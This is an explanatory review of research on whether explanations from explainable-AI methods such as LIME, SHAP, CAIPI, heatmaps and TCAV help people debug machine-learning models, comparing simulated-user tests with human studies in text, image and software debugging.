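# Why explanations that help debug AI models in simulated tests may not help real users

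## What debugging with explanations is and how it is tested

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that provides information about why a model gave a particular output or how it works in general. One of its main uses is debugging. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, so its faults usually come from the training data or what it learned from them, and often can't be traced to a line of code. A bug in this sense is a defect in the data or training that makes a model predict wrongly or rely on the wrong information. A model with the second kind of problem can still score well, because test data tend to share the quirks of the training data. Explanations are meant to reveal these faults so that people can fix them.

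Researchers have mostly used artificial conditions to test whether explanations help people debug models. They plant the bug themselves, use a program in place of the person reading the explanation, or set a task that is simpler than the real work. These tests are easy to run and score, but it is much less clear how well they predict what happens when a real person faces a bug that nobody planted.

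### The debugging loop

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) divide debugging with explanations into three steps in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, a survey of work on models that process language. Developers show people explanations of the model, the people give feedback, and the developers use that feedback to update the model. The developers may then repeat the steps with new explanations. The person giving feedback can be a developer, an expert such as a doctor who knows the subject better than the developers do, or an end user, who uses the model's outputs but had no part in building it.

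The survey's worked example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). The researchers trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, using 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups. It was right on 94.0% of the posts held back from training. Much of that accuracy came from words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Such a word is a spurious signal, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. To test the classifier elsewhere, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject. Its accuracy on those pages was 57.3%, when guessing would give about 50%.

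Ribeiro and colleagues then recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. The work required no knowledge of machine learning. Each person saw ten posts, each shown with ten words that had counted most towards the classifier's decision, and marked the words that should not count. The researchers deleted the marked words from the training data and retrained the classifier. Ten people in the first round produced ten new classifiers. Five more people then worked on each of these, producing 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250.

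Average accuracy rose with every round on the web pages, which no participant had seen or known about. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds took just under eleven minutes. Participants also largely agreed on which words to remove. Of the about 200 words removed in an average run, 174 were chosen by at least half of the users.

### Kinds of explanation

The word scores in that experiment came from LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper. LIME is a feature attribution method, meaning that it scores how much each part of the input counted towards the output. It treats the model as a black box. To explain the verdict on one post, it makes thousands of copies of the post with random words deleted, runs the classifier on every copy, and fits a simple weighted sum of words to the results, in which copies closer to the original count for more. The weights in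 the sum are the scores. Formally, LIME looks for the explanation

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where *f* is the model, *g* is a candidate simple model from a family *G*, and π<sub>x</sub> measures closeness to the input *x*. The term L is the mismatch between *f* and *g* in the neighbourhood of *x*, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, which here amounts to a cap on the number of words. The result describes the model only near that one input. A word that matters a great deal in one post may hardly matter in the next.

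To choose which posts to show, the LIME paper adds a procedure that picks a small set whose explanations together cover as many influential words as possible without repetition. In the 20 Newsgroups experiment, people who saw posts chosen this way improved the classifier more than people who saw random ones.

SHAP is the other widely used attribution method. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define it as a way of giving each feature an importance value for a particular prediction. They prove that, among methods that add up feature scores, only one has a certain set of desirable properties. The name refers to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together.

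Example-based explanations identify the training examples, rather than the parts of the input, that pushed the model towards an answer. They are suited to finding wrong labels, since a mislabelled example may be among those identified. Concept-based explanations describe a model in terms of ideas people would recognise, such as stripes or sarcasm. The best-known recent tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally representing one idea.

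Research papers and actual projects tend to focus on different kinds of explanation. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sorted 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences and found that 31% dealt with concept-based explanations and 18% with feature attribution. They also asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project of their own. Of these respondents, 70.6% had used feature attribution, spread over 16 techniques, and about half had debugging among their goals.

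### What a test can simulate

In a test of debugging, a researcher can replace the bug, the user, the task or the measure of success with something more convenient.

Researchers plant bugs because nobody has a full list of a model's natural faults, which makes it hard to tell whether a user has found them. With a planted bug, the researcher knows what the user should find. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) removed every negative sentence containing the word "movie" from a collection of sentences about films, so that a model trained on the rest learned to treat "movie" as praise. Its accuracy on test sentences with that word dropped to 47.5%. They compare this with an older method, in which researchers inserted the word "text" or "video" at a random place in each sentence. The older method produces broken English, which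 a reader can spot in the raw data without an explanation. A planted bug may therefore be much easier to find than the natural ones it stands for.

A simulated user is a program that stands in for a person. Ribeiro and colleagues used one before recruiting any people. They labeled a random quarter of the words untrustworthy and had the program reject a prediction whenever the LIME explanation implied that removing those words would change it. LIME did far better than the other methods tested. But the program already knew which words were bad and never overlooked one. This kind of test can show that an explanation contains the needed information, but not whether a person would find it. People who give feedback are also selective and imprecise in ways that such a program is not.

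The least visible simplification in these tests is in the task. Participants may have to choose between two classifiers or predict a model's output (forward simulation). Neither task is debugging, though both plausibly depend on the same understanding. Even when the task is to find a bug, Idahl and colleagues point out, researchers often show participants only examples in which the bug appears. In the "movie" data, the bug affects fewer than 3.3% of sentences, so someone who checked ten at random would have less than a 30% chance of seeing it, however good the explanations were.

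The last part is the measure of success. Researchers can ask whether an explanation matches the model's actual behaviour (its faithfulness), whether users like it, or whether the model is better afterwards. User satisfaction is a poor guide. For *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) built an assistant that teaches chess concepts, and they argue from their results that most explanations raise user satisfaction regardless of quality or correctness. If they are right, a study that compares user satisfaction with and without an explanation will favour almost any explanation.

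By these standards the 20 Newsgroups experiment was fairly realistic. The bug was natural, the participants were real people, and the researchers judged the outcome on web pages from outside the original data. But the task was artificial, because somebody else had already noticed that the classifier was faulty, and the participants only had to strike out words on a subject that most adults know something about.

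### Three levels of evaluation

The field's usual terms come from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which distinguishes three levels of evaluation.

- **Functionally grounded** evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal stand-in for a good explanation, such as using few features, and measures that. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it fits best once human experiments have already validated the general type of model, or when a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical.
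- **Human-grounded** evaluation puts real people on a simplified task. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what would have to change in the input to change the output. Lay participants will do, which makes these studies larger and cheaper.
- **Application-grounded** evaluation puts the people who do the work on the work itself, for instance doctors making diagnoses. The test is whether they do it better, and an important comparison is how well explanations written by other humans would have helped them.

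*Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a short overview of the field, cites the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues as a good example of human-grounded evaluation.

Doshi-Velez and Kim did not mean the cheaper levels of testing to replace the expensive one. They listed as open problems which stand-ins predict which real applications, and what a simplified task must keep to preserve the essence of the original. To find out, they suggested filling in a large table of real tasks against explanation methods and looking for patterns in the results. Each cell would need its own experiment in a real application, which they conceded would be expensive.

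Their scheme classifies tests by the people and the task, but not by the bug. A study can therefore have real experts use their ordinary tools and still test them on a bug that was planted.

### How often people take part

Every count so far has found that papers on explainable AI rarely test their explanations with people, though the counts differ by more than a factor of ten. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) covers 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the Scopus database. The researchers read the 253 whose titles or abstracts had terms suggesting tests with people, and found a human study in 128, or 0.7% of the total.

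That figure is a minimum, because a paper was counted as having no human study if its abstract lacked the expected phrases, such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and nobody opened it to check. An abstract that mentions experiments "with human subjects", as the one by Ribeiro and colleagues does, would have been missed. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would only bring the share to 7%. The newer count by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests the error was about that large or slightly larger. Of their 617 conference papers, 11% included a user study, while 56% reported a test of faithfulness. They had a language model read the papers, and its answers matched their own in 88% of a sample of 25. Their count did not include conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

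The existing human studies are often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Others relied on two or three experts, or used college students in place of pilots and doctors. Suh and colleagues also found evaluations that only asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether they found the method explainable.

Research on debugging in particular looks better. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found 15 studies that used feedback on explanations to update a language-processing model. Seven used participants the researchers had selected, three used crowd workers, four used only simulated feedback, and one did not report its set-up. In three of the four simulated studies, the researchers had also created the bug themselves by putting wrong labels into the training data. Thirteen of the 15 studies involved sorting texts into categories, a task lay people find easy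 to follow, and five used the 20 Newsgroups dataset.

*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) studies the running commentary that language models write on the actions of an autonomous system. Its central assumption is that a well-written but wrong commentary will mislead the operator who reads it. The researchers write of this assumption, "We do not test it", and add that a study with around ten participants could show whether it holds.

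### The precedent from ordinary software

Software engineers debated this before machine-learning researchers did. For decades they have built tools that rank the lines of an ordinary program by how likely each is to contain the fault. The usual method compares failing and passing test runs, and gives a high score to lines that are executed in the failing runs but mostly skipped in the passing ones.

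Researchers rated such tools by the share of the program that a programmer would have to read before reaching the faulty line. The score is based on a simulated user who reads down the tool's ranked list in order and recognises the fault on sight. One tool looked excellent by this measure. In NanoXML, a small library of 4,408 lines, it placed the fault at rank 83, so the simulated user would read less than 2% of the code.

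*Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (Parnin and Orso, 2011) tested whether programmers behave that way. The main experiment had 24 graduate students, several of whom had worked in industry. Each student had 30 minutes to find and fix a fault in a version of Tetris, where a square block rose instead of turning on the spot, and another 30 minutes for the fault in NanoXML. Half had the ranked list for Tetris and the other half for NanoXML. When they didn't have the list, they used the ordinary debugging tools in their programming environment.

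The list made little difference on average. On Tetris, the students took 12 minutes 42 seconds with it and 14 minutes 14 seconds without it. On NanoXML, the times were 20:16 and 22:30. Neither difference was statistically significant. Among the ten students who finished both tasks, those with the list were clearly faster on Tetris, at 8:51 against 14:28. This is the study's main positive result, but it is weak because Parnin and Orso selected those ten based on their performance in the experiment itself.

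In a test with ten more students, the researchers moved the NanoXML fault by hand from rank 83 to rank 16, which should have been a large improvement by the standard score. Students with the altered list took 18:30 on average and those with the original list took 15:12, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups that small.

The score was misleading for two reasons, both visible in the logs. First, students jumped around the list instead of reading down it. They skipped ten places at a time on average, searching for lines that fitted a hunch they already had. Second, most students who saw the fault did not recognise it. Ten students in the main experiment clicked on the faulty line, but only one stopped there. The other nine kept using the tool for another ten minutes on average. Students could not tell from a line of code alone what was wrong with it, and some gave up on the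 list after too many false leads.

Two faults and a few dozen students are limited evidence, and none of the students had seen the code before. In *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful*, Xia, Bao and colleagues (2016) responded by testing 36 professional developers on 16 real bugs from four larger programs. The developers needed 11 minutes per bug with an accurate tool, 16 with a mediocre one and 26 with none. This is good evidence that a ranked list can help working programmers. However, the researchers simulated the tools, placing the faulty line in the top five for the accurate tool and between sixth and tenth for the mediocre one, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real tool would rank it that high.

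Correct suggestions can help people debug, and wrong ones can mislead them. Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024), in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, gave 40 students fixes that a program or a developer had written for nine real defects. Some fixes were correct, while others passed every available test but left the defect in place. Of the participants with a correct suggestion, 93.3% repaired the defect. Of those with a deceptive one, 67.5% submitted a patch that passed the tests without repairing the defect, and experienced programmers were no better at noticing. A benchmark that only runs the tests cannot distinguish the two kinds of suggestion. Eladawy and colleagues cite a count in which fewer than 7% of papers on such repair tools include any evaluation with users.

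Simulated results can also hold up with real users. In *Enlightened Debugging*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2018), including Orso, present Enlighten, a tool designed in response to the failure of the ranked list. Enlighten picks a suspicious step in the failing run, shows the programmer its inputs and outputs, and asks whether those values are right, rather than asking the programmer to judge a line of code. It uses the answer to refine the ranking, then asks its next question.

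Li and colleagues first tested Enlighten with a simulated user, a program that answered each question by running the same step in a corrected copy of the code. The test covered 1,807 faults, of which 27 were real and 1,780 were planted by making small automatic changes to working programs. Within ten questions, Enlighten found over 96% of the planted faults and 85% of the real ones. A single question was enough for 80% of the planted faults but only 11 of the 27 real ones. When the researchers made the simulated user accept wrong values as correct up to 30% of the time, Enlighten needed about 43% more questions but still nearly always found the fault.

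Li and colleagues then tested Enlighten with 24 graduate students on four real faults, including the NanoXML fault from the 2011 study. Each student did one task with Enlighten and one with whatever debugging methods they liked. On the two easier faults, everyone succeeded, and the average time fell from 15.5 minutes without Enlighten to 9.4 with it. On the two harder faults, the success rate rose from 58.3% to 100%, and the average time for those who succeeded fell from 23.2 minutes to 9.5. Both groups could ask what a piece of code was meant to do, which a programmer working alone could not. Li and colleagues allowed this because people in pilot runs had given up on unfamiliar code.

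The simulation predicted the direction of the result correctly but underestimated the effort. The students needed 67% more questions than the perfect simulated user, a larger increase than the simulation had predicted even for a user who errs 30% of the time. However, 71% of the students needed exactly as many questions as the perfect simulated user, and the rest accounted for all of the excess. A likely reason that the result held for real users at all is that both the students and the simulated user had to say whether a value was correct, which a programmer can often tell by looking. The percentage score for ranked lists was based on the assumption that programmers could do the same with a bare line of code.

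## Correcting a text classifier by marking the wrong words

In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso and Kersting (2019) proposed CAIPI, a method in which a user corrects a classifier's reasons as well as its answers. They tested the corrections only with a simulated user. A program seems able to replace a person at marking irrelevant words without much loss, since most adults can see that "Posting", for example, has nothing to do with religion.

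### A simulated user that makes no mistakes

CAIPI extends active learning, a training method that starts with a few labelled examples and then adds labels for the unlabelled examples likely to improve the model most. Teso and Kersting's text experiment used the atheism and Christianity posts from 20 Newsgroups. Each round had five steps.

1. The system selects the unlabelled post that the classifier is least certain about, and the classifier predicts its label.
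2. LIME lists the words that counted most towards the prediction.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label. If it is right but some of the listed words should not count, the user marks those words.
4. CAIPI turns the marks into new training examples. In the standard version, these are copies of the post with the same label but with a marked word changed.
5. The classifier trains again on the enlarged set.

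The set of marked words is

$$C=\{\,j : |w_j|>0 \ \text{and the user believes word } j \text{ is irrelevant}\,\}$$

where *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight LIME gives to word *j*. With *c* copies for each marked word, CAIPI adds *c* × |*C*| examples. The copies differ in the marked word but share a label, which pushes a simple linear classifier to give that word a weight near zero.

A simulated user needs a list of the relevant words. Teso and Kersting made one with feature selection, a statistical procedure for picking out informative words, which selected about a fifth of the words. If a post contained *k* relevant words, LIME showed the *k* words it ranked highest. The program simulating the user then marked every word shown that was not on the list, without ever making a mistake or getting tired.

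With these corrections, the classifier's explanations matched the key better throughout training than those of a classifier that received only labels. Teso and Kersting show this as a curve. The longer version of the paper, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), adds a curve for prediction quality, but neither version gives a number for the gain for text.

The figures they do give come from pictures of clothing. They added a small patch to a corner of each picture. The patch's shade revealed the correct label in the training data but was random in the test data. Without corrections, the network scored 97.8% on the training pictures and 48.2% on the test pictures. Adding one corrected copy of every training picture raised the test score to 82.1%, and adding five raised it to 85.8%. The dataset has 70,000 pictures, so these results are closer to an upper limit on what corrections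 can achieve than a prediction of what a person would achieve.

The text experiment is weaker evidence about debugging than it looks. Teso and Kersting first removed the posts' headers and footers, where words like "Posting" and "Host" mostly occur. The answer key also came from the data. Feature selection favours words that predict the label, so a remaining spurious word could easily have been marked relevant in the key. The experiment shows that a classifier can learn from consistent corrections, but not that the corrections removed a bug.

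A correction may fail because of the model rather than the person who made it, since even perfect corrections don't always work. In a third test, on small grids of coloured squares, two different rules fitted every example equally well, and the simulated user tried to push the classifier towards one of them. A standard classifier hardly responded, but a variant that tends to use few features moved clearly towards whichever rule the researchers had chosen.

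Teso and Kersting's study included 17 students, but the students made no corrections. They knew the right rule and watched three recorded training sessions with identical predictions. With no explanations, 35% believed the system had learned the rule. That rose to 65% when the explanations came to match the rule, and fell to 12% when they didn't. So the students could draw the right conclusion from a simple explanation. The study didn't test whether they could supply the corrections, and Teso and Kersting accept in a footnote that real corrections may be incomplete or noisy.

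### What people mark

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni collect the evidence on what people do when they can respond to an explanation. In one of the early studies they describe, *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009) tested a classifier that sorted emails, in person, with fewer than 100 participants. Participants could give feedback in any form. They wanted to add and remove words, but also to change how much a word counted and to combine several words into one clue. Most feedback drew on common sense and knowledge of English. Some participants did not understand how the absence of a word could make the classifier more certain.

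In *Explainable Active Learning*, a study of a task outside language processing, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2021) found that people mostly comment on the few features that differ most from what they expected and ignore the rest. Lay people in particular were poor at numerical corrections, such as saying how much weight a feature should have. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also cite two studies, from 2010 and 2011, in which people did not want to be asked for labels over and over, which is the basic routine of active learning.

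These habits make the omissions systematic. Users will probably mark a word that looks absurd in an explanation, but may not mark an equally spurious word that sounds relevant. The survey also warns of "local decision pitfalls", where fixes that each improve one prediction together make the model worse overall.

People's marks can still be useful, as the rising accuracy in the 20 Newsgroups experiment showed. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) cites another success, EluciDebug, a tool that showed people the important words behind each prediction and let them say which words mattered for each class. Its users understood and corrected the classifier's mistakes better than people whose system had neither feature.

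### An illustrative example

Some invented numbers show how much a perfect simulated user can overstate the result. Suppose an explanation lists ten words, of which three are artefacts (spurious signals) and seven are good. A person catches each artefact with probability 0.6 and wrongly removes each good word with probability 0.1. If three people vote and their errors are independent, the chance that a majority marks a word is

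$$m(p)=3p^2-2p^3$$

where *p* is the chance that one person marks it. That gives 0.648 for an artefact and 0.028 for a good word.

| Who decides | Artefacts removed, of 3 | Good words removed, of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect program | 3 | 0 |
| One person | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Majority of three people, independent errors | 1.94 | 0.20 |
| Any one of three people, independent errors | 2.81 | 1.90 |
| Majority of three people, identical errors | 1.8 | 0.7 |

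One person gets the whole list right only about one time in ten. Majority voting mainly keeps good words from being removed and does little to find more artefacts. Removing a word whenever anyone marks it eliminates nearly all the artefacts, but also almost two good words. Voting makes things worse when most people miss an artefact. If each person has a 40% chance of marking it, a majority of three catches it only 35% of the time.

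Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend relying on collective feedback, but its value depends on people making different mistakes. If all three people make the same ones, the second and third add nothing. Partly shared errors are harder to notice. Suppose each person catches two of the artefacts with probability 0.9 and always misses the third because it sounds relevant. The average catch rate is still 0.6, and a majority vote of three still removes an expected 1.94 artefacts. But adding voters can't raise the total above two, whereas 25 people with the same average catch rate and independent errors would remove about 2.5.

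Checking whether people agree can't reveal this problem. The participants in the 20 Newsgroups experiment largely agreed on which words to remove, but they would have done so whether they shared good judgement or a blind spot. Testing on web pages from outside the original data showed that their choices were good on the whole. Teso and Kersting suggest handling noisy corrections by giving the extra training examples less weight, but that would also weaken the good corrections unless the bad ones could be identified.

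### Trust after giving feedback

End users who correct a model also have to decide whether to keep using it. Two experiments published in 2020 reached opposite conclusions about how giving feedback affects users' trust.

Smith-Renner and colleagues asked 180 crowd workers to imagine that they had to sort their boss's emails into hockey and baseball, and to judge a classifier that might help. The classifier was trained on only 16 emails and labeled 76.5% of the test emails correctly. Each participant reviewed 20 emails, five of which the classifier got wrong. Half the participants saw the three most influential words highlighted. Separately, a third of all participants could give no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the label, and a third named three words the classifier should use.

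Explanations lowered trust and raised frustration, presumably because they exposed how poor the classifier was. Letting people give feedback raised trust and lowered frustration, so people who saw explanations but could not respond had an especially bad experience. In a second experiment, Smith-Renner and colleagues gave 180 people a classifier that was about 95% accurate. These people were less frustrated, and asking them for words without showing them an explanation reduced their trust.

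Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, tested 153 crowd workers on a system that supposedly drew boxes around human faces in pictures. The researchers had drawn the boxes by hand. Participants reviewed three rounds of 30 pictures. Some corrected the errors by deleting boxes and drawing new ones, and the researchers told this group that the system would learn from the corrections between rounds. The others only said whether each result was right. The system's accuracy either rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%, with 18 errors in total in each case.

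People who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, regardless of how its accuracy changed. The effect on trust was statistically significant but small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an error makes it more memorable.

Noticing errors can't by itself explain why the two experiments disagree, because every participant in both, including those who gave no feedback, had to judge every output. But giving feedback involved different work in each. In the face experiment, people only had to confirm a correct result but had to delete or draw boxes for a wrong one, so nearly all their effort went into errors. In the email experiment, the people who suggested words to the classifier did so for every email, whether it was classified correctly or not.

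The two studies also differed in when the model was supposed to improve. Smith-Renner and colleagues told participants that the classifier would use their feedback after the last email. They then asked whether participants would trust it with their boss's inbox, without showing them any new predictions, so some may have been rating the better classifier they expected. Honeycutt and colleagues showed participants two rounds of supposed updates before asking whether the system "performs reliably".

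A follow-up by the same team weakens the original finding. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) repeated the face experiment with accuracy fixed at 80%, combining new participants with some of the 2020 data for a total of 107 people. They varied separately whether people corrected boxes and whether they believed the system was learning. Neither significantly affected trust, although they report in the abstract that feedback lowered it. People who corrected boxes did have a worse impression of how the system had changed.

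Two experiments in the same paper are much closer to having users mark the wrong words. A classifier sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks and highlighted the five words that most influenced each result. The researchers had planted a bug by reversing the classifier's associations for "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture". Some participants only reviewed the results, some also corrected labels, and some also edited the list of words. Feedback had no significant effect on trust among 144 crowd workers or among 94 computer science students.

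Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to subjectivity. A picture either contains a face or doesn't, but no single list of five words is correct, so editing the list may feel more like teaching the system than fixing its mistakes. They acknowledge that they did not test the effect of subjectivity separately, and that the text experiments also differed in showing explanations. There is therefore little evidence that marking words damages trust, and some evidence that it helps when the model is visibly poor.

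Participants in every group of the textbook experiments also thought the classifier was becoming more accurate, although it was right 80% of the time in every round. Someone who relied on that impression when debugging a classifier could easily stop too early.

The models in these trust experiments did not learn from people's feedback during use. The researchers simulated the learning to separate the effect of giving feedback from the effect of getting a better model. Teso and Kersting did test a model that learned from feedback, but they simulated the user. Even in the 20 Newsgroups experiment, where human marks did change the classifier, new people took over in each round, whereas a real end user would make imperfect corrections and then have to use the resulting model.

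### Learning when to rely on a model

Debugging might also train people to recognize when a model is likely to be wrong. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested this in *To Err Is AI!* with 234 people recruited online. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, first alone and then with a model's prediction and ten words highlighted by LIME. They judged ten reviews before the training and ten after it, and the model was right on eight of each ten.

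In between, three groups debugged the model on eight more reviews. They adjusted the highlights, said whether the model's prediction was correct, and then saw what they had missed. These three groups differed only in the order of the reviews. A fourth group judged eight reviews in the ordinary way.

Debugging did not help the participants who did it. Their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When their first answer differed from the model's, they switched to its answer 28% of the time, down from 34%, even though the model was better at the task than they were. Participants across all four groups estimated that the model was right on about 5.8 reviews in ten, both before and after. Overreliance, the usual worry about explanations, was not their main problem.

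He and colleagues suggest that seeing the model's weaknesses early discouraged people from relying on it. That is plausible, because they had set the model's accuracy at 50% for the debugging reviews, well below its usual 80%. Switching also fell from 39% to 29% in the group that saw the worst cases first. However, the changes in reliance did not differ significantly across the four groups, including the one that did no debugging. Tiredness may have contributed, as the session took 51 minutes on average instead of the planned 30.

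The choice of task also limits how far the result applies. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni consider deceptive reviews unsuitable for this kind of debugging because lay people are generally bad at spotting them. Someone who can't tell whether a review is fake has little basis for saying which of its words should count.

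## Finding planted shortcuts in image classifiers

People who mark irrelevant words can read all the words, but people checking an image classifier may overlook a spurious signal such as a slight blur, and the pictures they check may not contain it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would reveal such a signal to someone who didn't already know about it. They give the example of an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays.

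### Tying a signal to one class

One of their tasks was to estimate a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. The dataset had 12,282 training pictures in five classes, from infancy to after puberty. Adebayo and colleagues altered every training picture in the pre-puberty class by pasting on the hospital tag "MGH", adding vertical stripes, or blurring the background. They planted the same signals in knee X-rays and in pictures of ten dog breeds. Only one class had the signal each time, so a network could identify that class from the signal alone.

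A network that could use a signal might still ignore it, so the researchers measured reliance with what they call the spurious score. They took pictures without the signal that the network did not assign to the tied class, added the signal, and counted how often the network switched to that class:

$$SC_{c,j}(f)=\Pr\left[\,f(x^{+c})=j \;\middle|\; f(x)\neq j\,\right]$$

where *f*(*x*) is the class the network predicts for picture *x*, *c* is the signal, *x*<sup>+*c*</sup> is the same picture with the signal added, and *j* is the tied class. If the tag makes the network call 90 out of 100 such X-rays pre-puberty, the score is 0.90. A network counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

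These cut-offs exclude networks that respond to a signal only some of the time. Natural faults may often be this weak, which would presumably make them harder to find.

### Three ways to score an explanation

Most of the explanations were heatmaps, which show feature attributions as colours on a picture. The simplest of the four heatmap methods is the plain gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if a pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages this over many noisy copies of the picture. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. Guided Backpropagation changes the gradient calculation by discarding negative values on the way back through the network.

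Adebayo and colleagues had both faulty and sound networks, so they could compare the heatmaps of the two. They defined three measures:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{K-SSD}&=S\big(E_{\text{faulty}}(x^{+}),\,m\big)\\ \text{CCM}&=S\big(E_{\text{faulty}}(x),\,E_{\text{sound}}(x)\big)\\ \text{FAM}&=S\big(E_{\text{sound}}(x^{+}),\,E_{\text{faulty}}(x^{+})\big)\end{aligned}$$

*E*(*x*) is the explanation of a network's output for a clean picture, and *E*(*x*<sup>+</sup>) is the explanation for the same picture with the signal added. The ideal heatmap *m* puts all the importance on the signal. *S* is a standard measure of how similar two pictures look, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

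The known spurious signal detection measure (K-SSD) applies when the user already suspects the tag and checks X-rays that have it. A high value is good because it means the heatmap highlights the tag.

CCM, the cause-for-concern measure, applies when the user suspects nothing and sees only clean X-rays. Here a high value is bad, because the user can't detect a faulty network from heatmaps that look just like a sound network's.

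FAM, the false alarm measure, compares the two networks on X-rays that have the tag. A high value is also bad, because it means a sound network's heatmap looks like a faulty one's, so a user might reject a good model.

### Reading the bone-age results

These are the average scores for the hospital tag in the hand X-rays.

| Method | Known signal (high is good) | Cause for concern (low is good) | False alarm (low is good) |
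|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Guided Backpropagation does best on the known-signal measure, which tests whether a method points to a known tag, but worst on the other two. Its heatmaps for the faulty and the sound network are very alike on clean X-rays, at 0.75, and score 0.68 on tagged ones.

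This can happen because the known-signal measure involves only one network. A method that highlights any sharply drawn object will highlight the tag, whether or not the network uses it. Independent evidence suggests that Guided Backpropagation behaves roughly like this. In an earlier paper, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) found that the method's heatmaps hardly changed when they reset the upper layers of a trained network to random values, which destroys most of what the network has learned.

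The other methods have a milder form of the same problem. The researchers also compared the sound network's heatmaps with the ideal heatmap for a faulty one. For the plain gradient on hand X-rays, the sound network scored 0.56 and the faulty network 0.65. On dog pictures, the sound network scored higher, at 0.76 to the faulty network's 0.71. A user who saw the tag highlighted in a dog picture would have learned very little about whether the network relied on it.

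The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown tag. Yet three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by their own rule, so the faulty network's heatmaps did look different from the sound network's. That difference may not be useful, because gradient heatmaps are grainy and two sound networks trained from different random starting points might differ just as much. The engineer in the example also has no sound network to compare with. We can't tell from these scores whether she would notice anything, so a test with people is needed.

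The heatmaps failed to reveal the blur even when the researchers knew about it. On hand X-rays, the known-signal scores fell to between 0.13 and 0.21, and the best score on any of the three tasks was 0.35.

### Concepts and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two explanation methods that don't produce heatmaps. One was TCAV, a concept-based method. The user collects pictures that share a feature, and TCAV estimates how strongly the network's score for a class depends on that feature. For the hand X-rays, the concepts were the regions a radiologist inspects, such as the wrist and particular finger joints. When the researchers added the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV showed that the faulty network relied on it, but it did not show this for the blur.

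With only the medical concepts, a statistical test found no significant difference between the faulty and the sound network. This doesn't show that the results were the same, but it fits how TCAV works, since TCAV only tests concepts that the user thought to include. A related method, ACE, finds its own concepts by cutting pictures into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

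Influence functions rank the training pictures by their influence on a prediction. For an X-ray with the tag, the faulty network's top-ranked training pictures included more tagged ones. But the user has to choose a tagged X-ray and then notice what the results have in common. The usual quality score for this method is the share of top-ranked pictures that belong to the correct class. The planted signals raised this score, so a user who relied on it would have trusted the faulty network more.

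In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers planted a patch in training pictures of sheep, and the network learned to use it as a shortcut. A method that analyses only the test picture can't highlight the patch if that picture doesn't contain it. Their method traces the prediction back to pixels in the training pictures, where the patch is visible.

### What 200 people recommended

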